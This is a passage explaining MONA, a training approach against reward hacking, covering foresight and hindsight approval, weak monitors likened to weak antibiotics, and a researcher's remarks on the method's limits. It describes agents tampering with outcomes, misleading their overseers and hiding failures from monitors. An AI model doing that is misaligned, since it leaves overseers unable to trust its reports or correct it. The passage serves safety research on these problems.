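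The outcome in the television experiment was resolution, which was exactly what the shopper cared about, but the loan experiment used biased labels, so rewarding the agent for matching them taught it the bias. In long tasks, a teacher may be unable to check whether an outcome measures what she wants or whether the agent has tampered with it.

Judging an action with foresight is also harder than judging it with hindsight. If an agent sends an email, a teacher using hindsight can wait for the reply before judging the email, while a MONA teacher has to judge it as soon as the agent sends it. She could instead wait for the result and then rate each earlier action separately, which would still limit the agent's optimisation to one step. But if several of those actions had misled her about the result, she would approve of them all.

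She could instead study the outcomes of past projects to improve her general judgement, and then rate new actions before seeing their results. This would give her some of the benefit of hindsight without rewarding an action for its own result. Successful hacks among the past projects could still mislead her, so she would need to investigate how each project succeeded.

Farquhar and colleagues advised developers of early 2025 systems to improve monitoring before adopting MONA, because people could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They would use MONA earlier if even rare disguised failures were unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. They compare ordinary training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, since it can favour the behaviour the monitor fails to catch.

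In June 2025, Lindner told Filan that the experiments did not resemble how anyone would build a good coding agent, and that he most wanted follow-up work to provide realistic demonstrations. The team had tried more complex tasks, but the agents of the time did not explore enough reasonable strategies for training to work. He expected this to be much easier with newer models. He also thought that collecting approval would probably take more resources than MONA's simpler optimisation saves, although good early feedback might reduce the number of attempts an agent needs.
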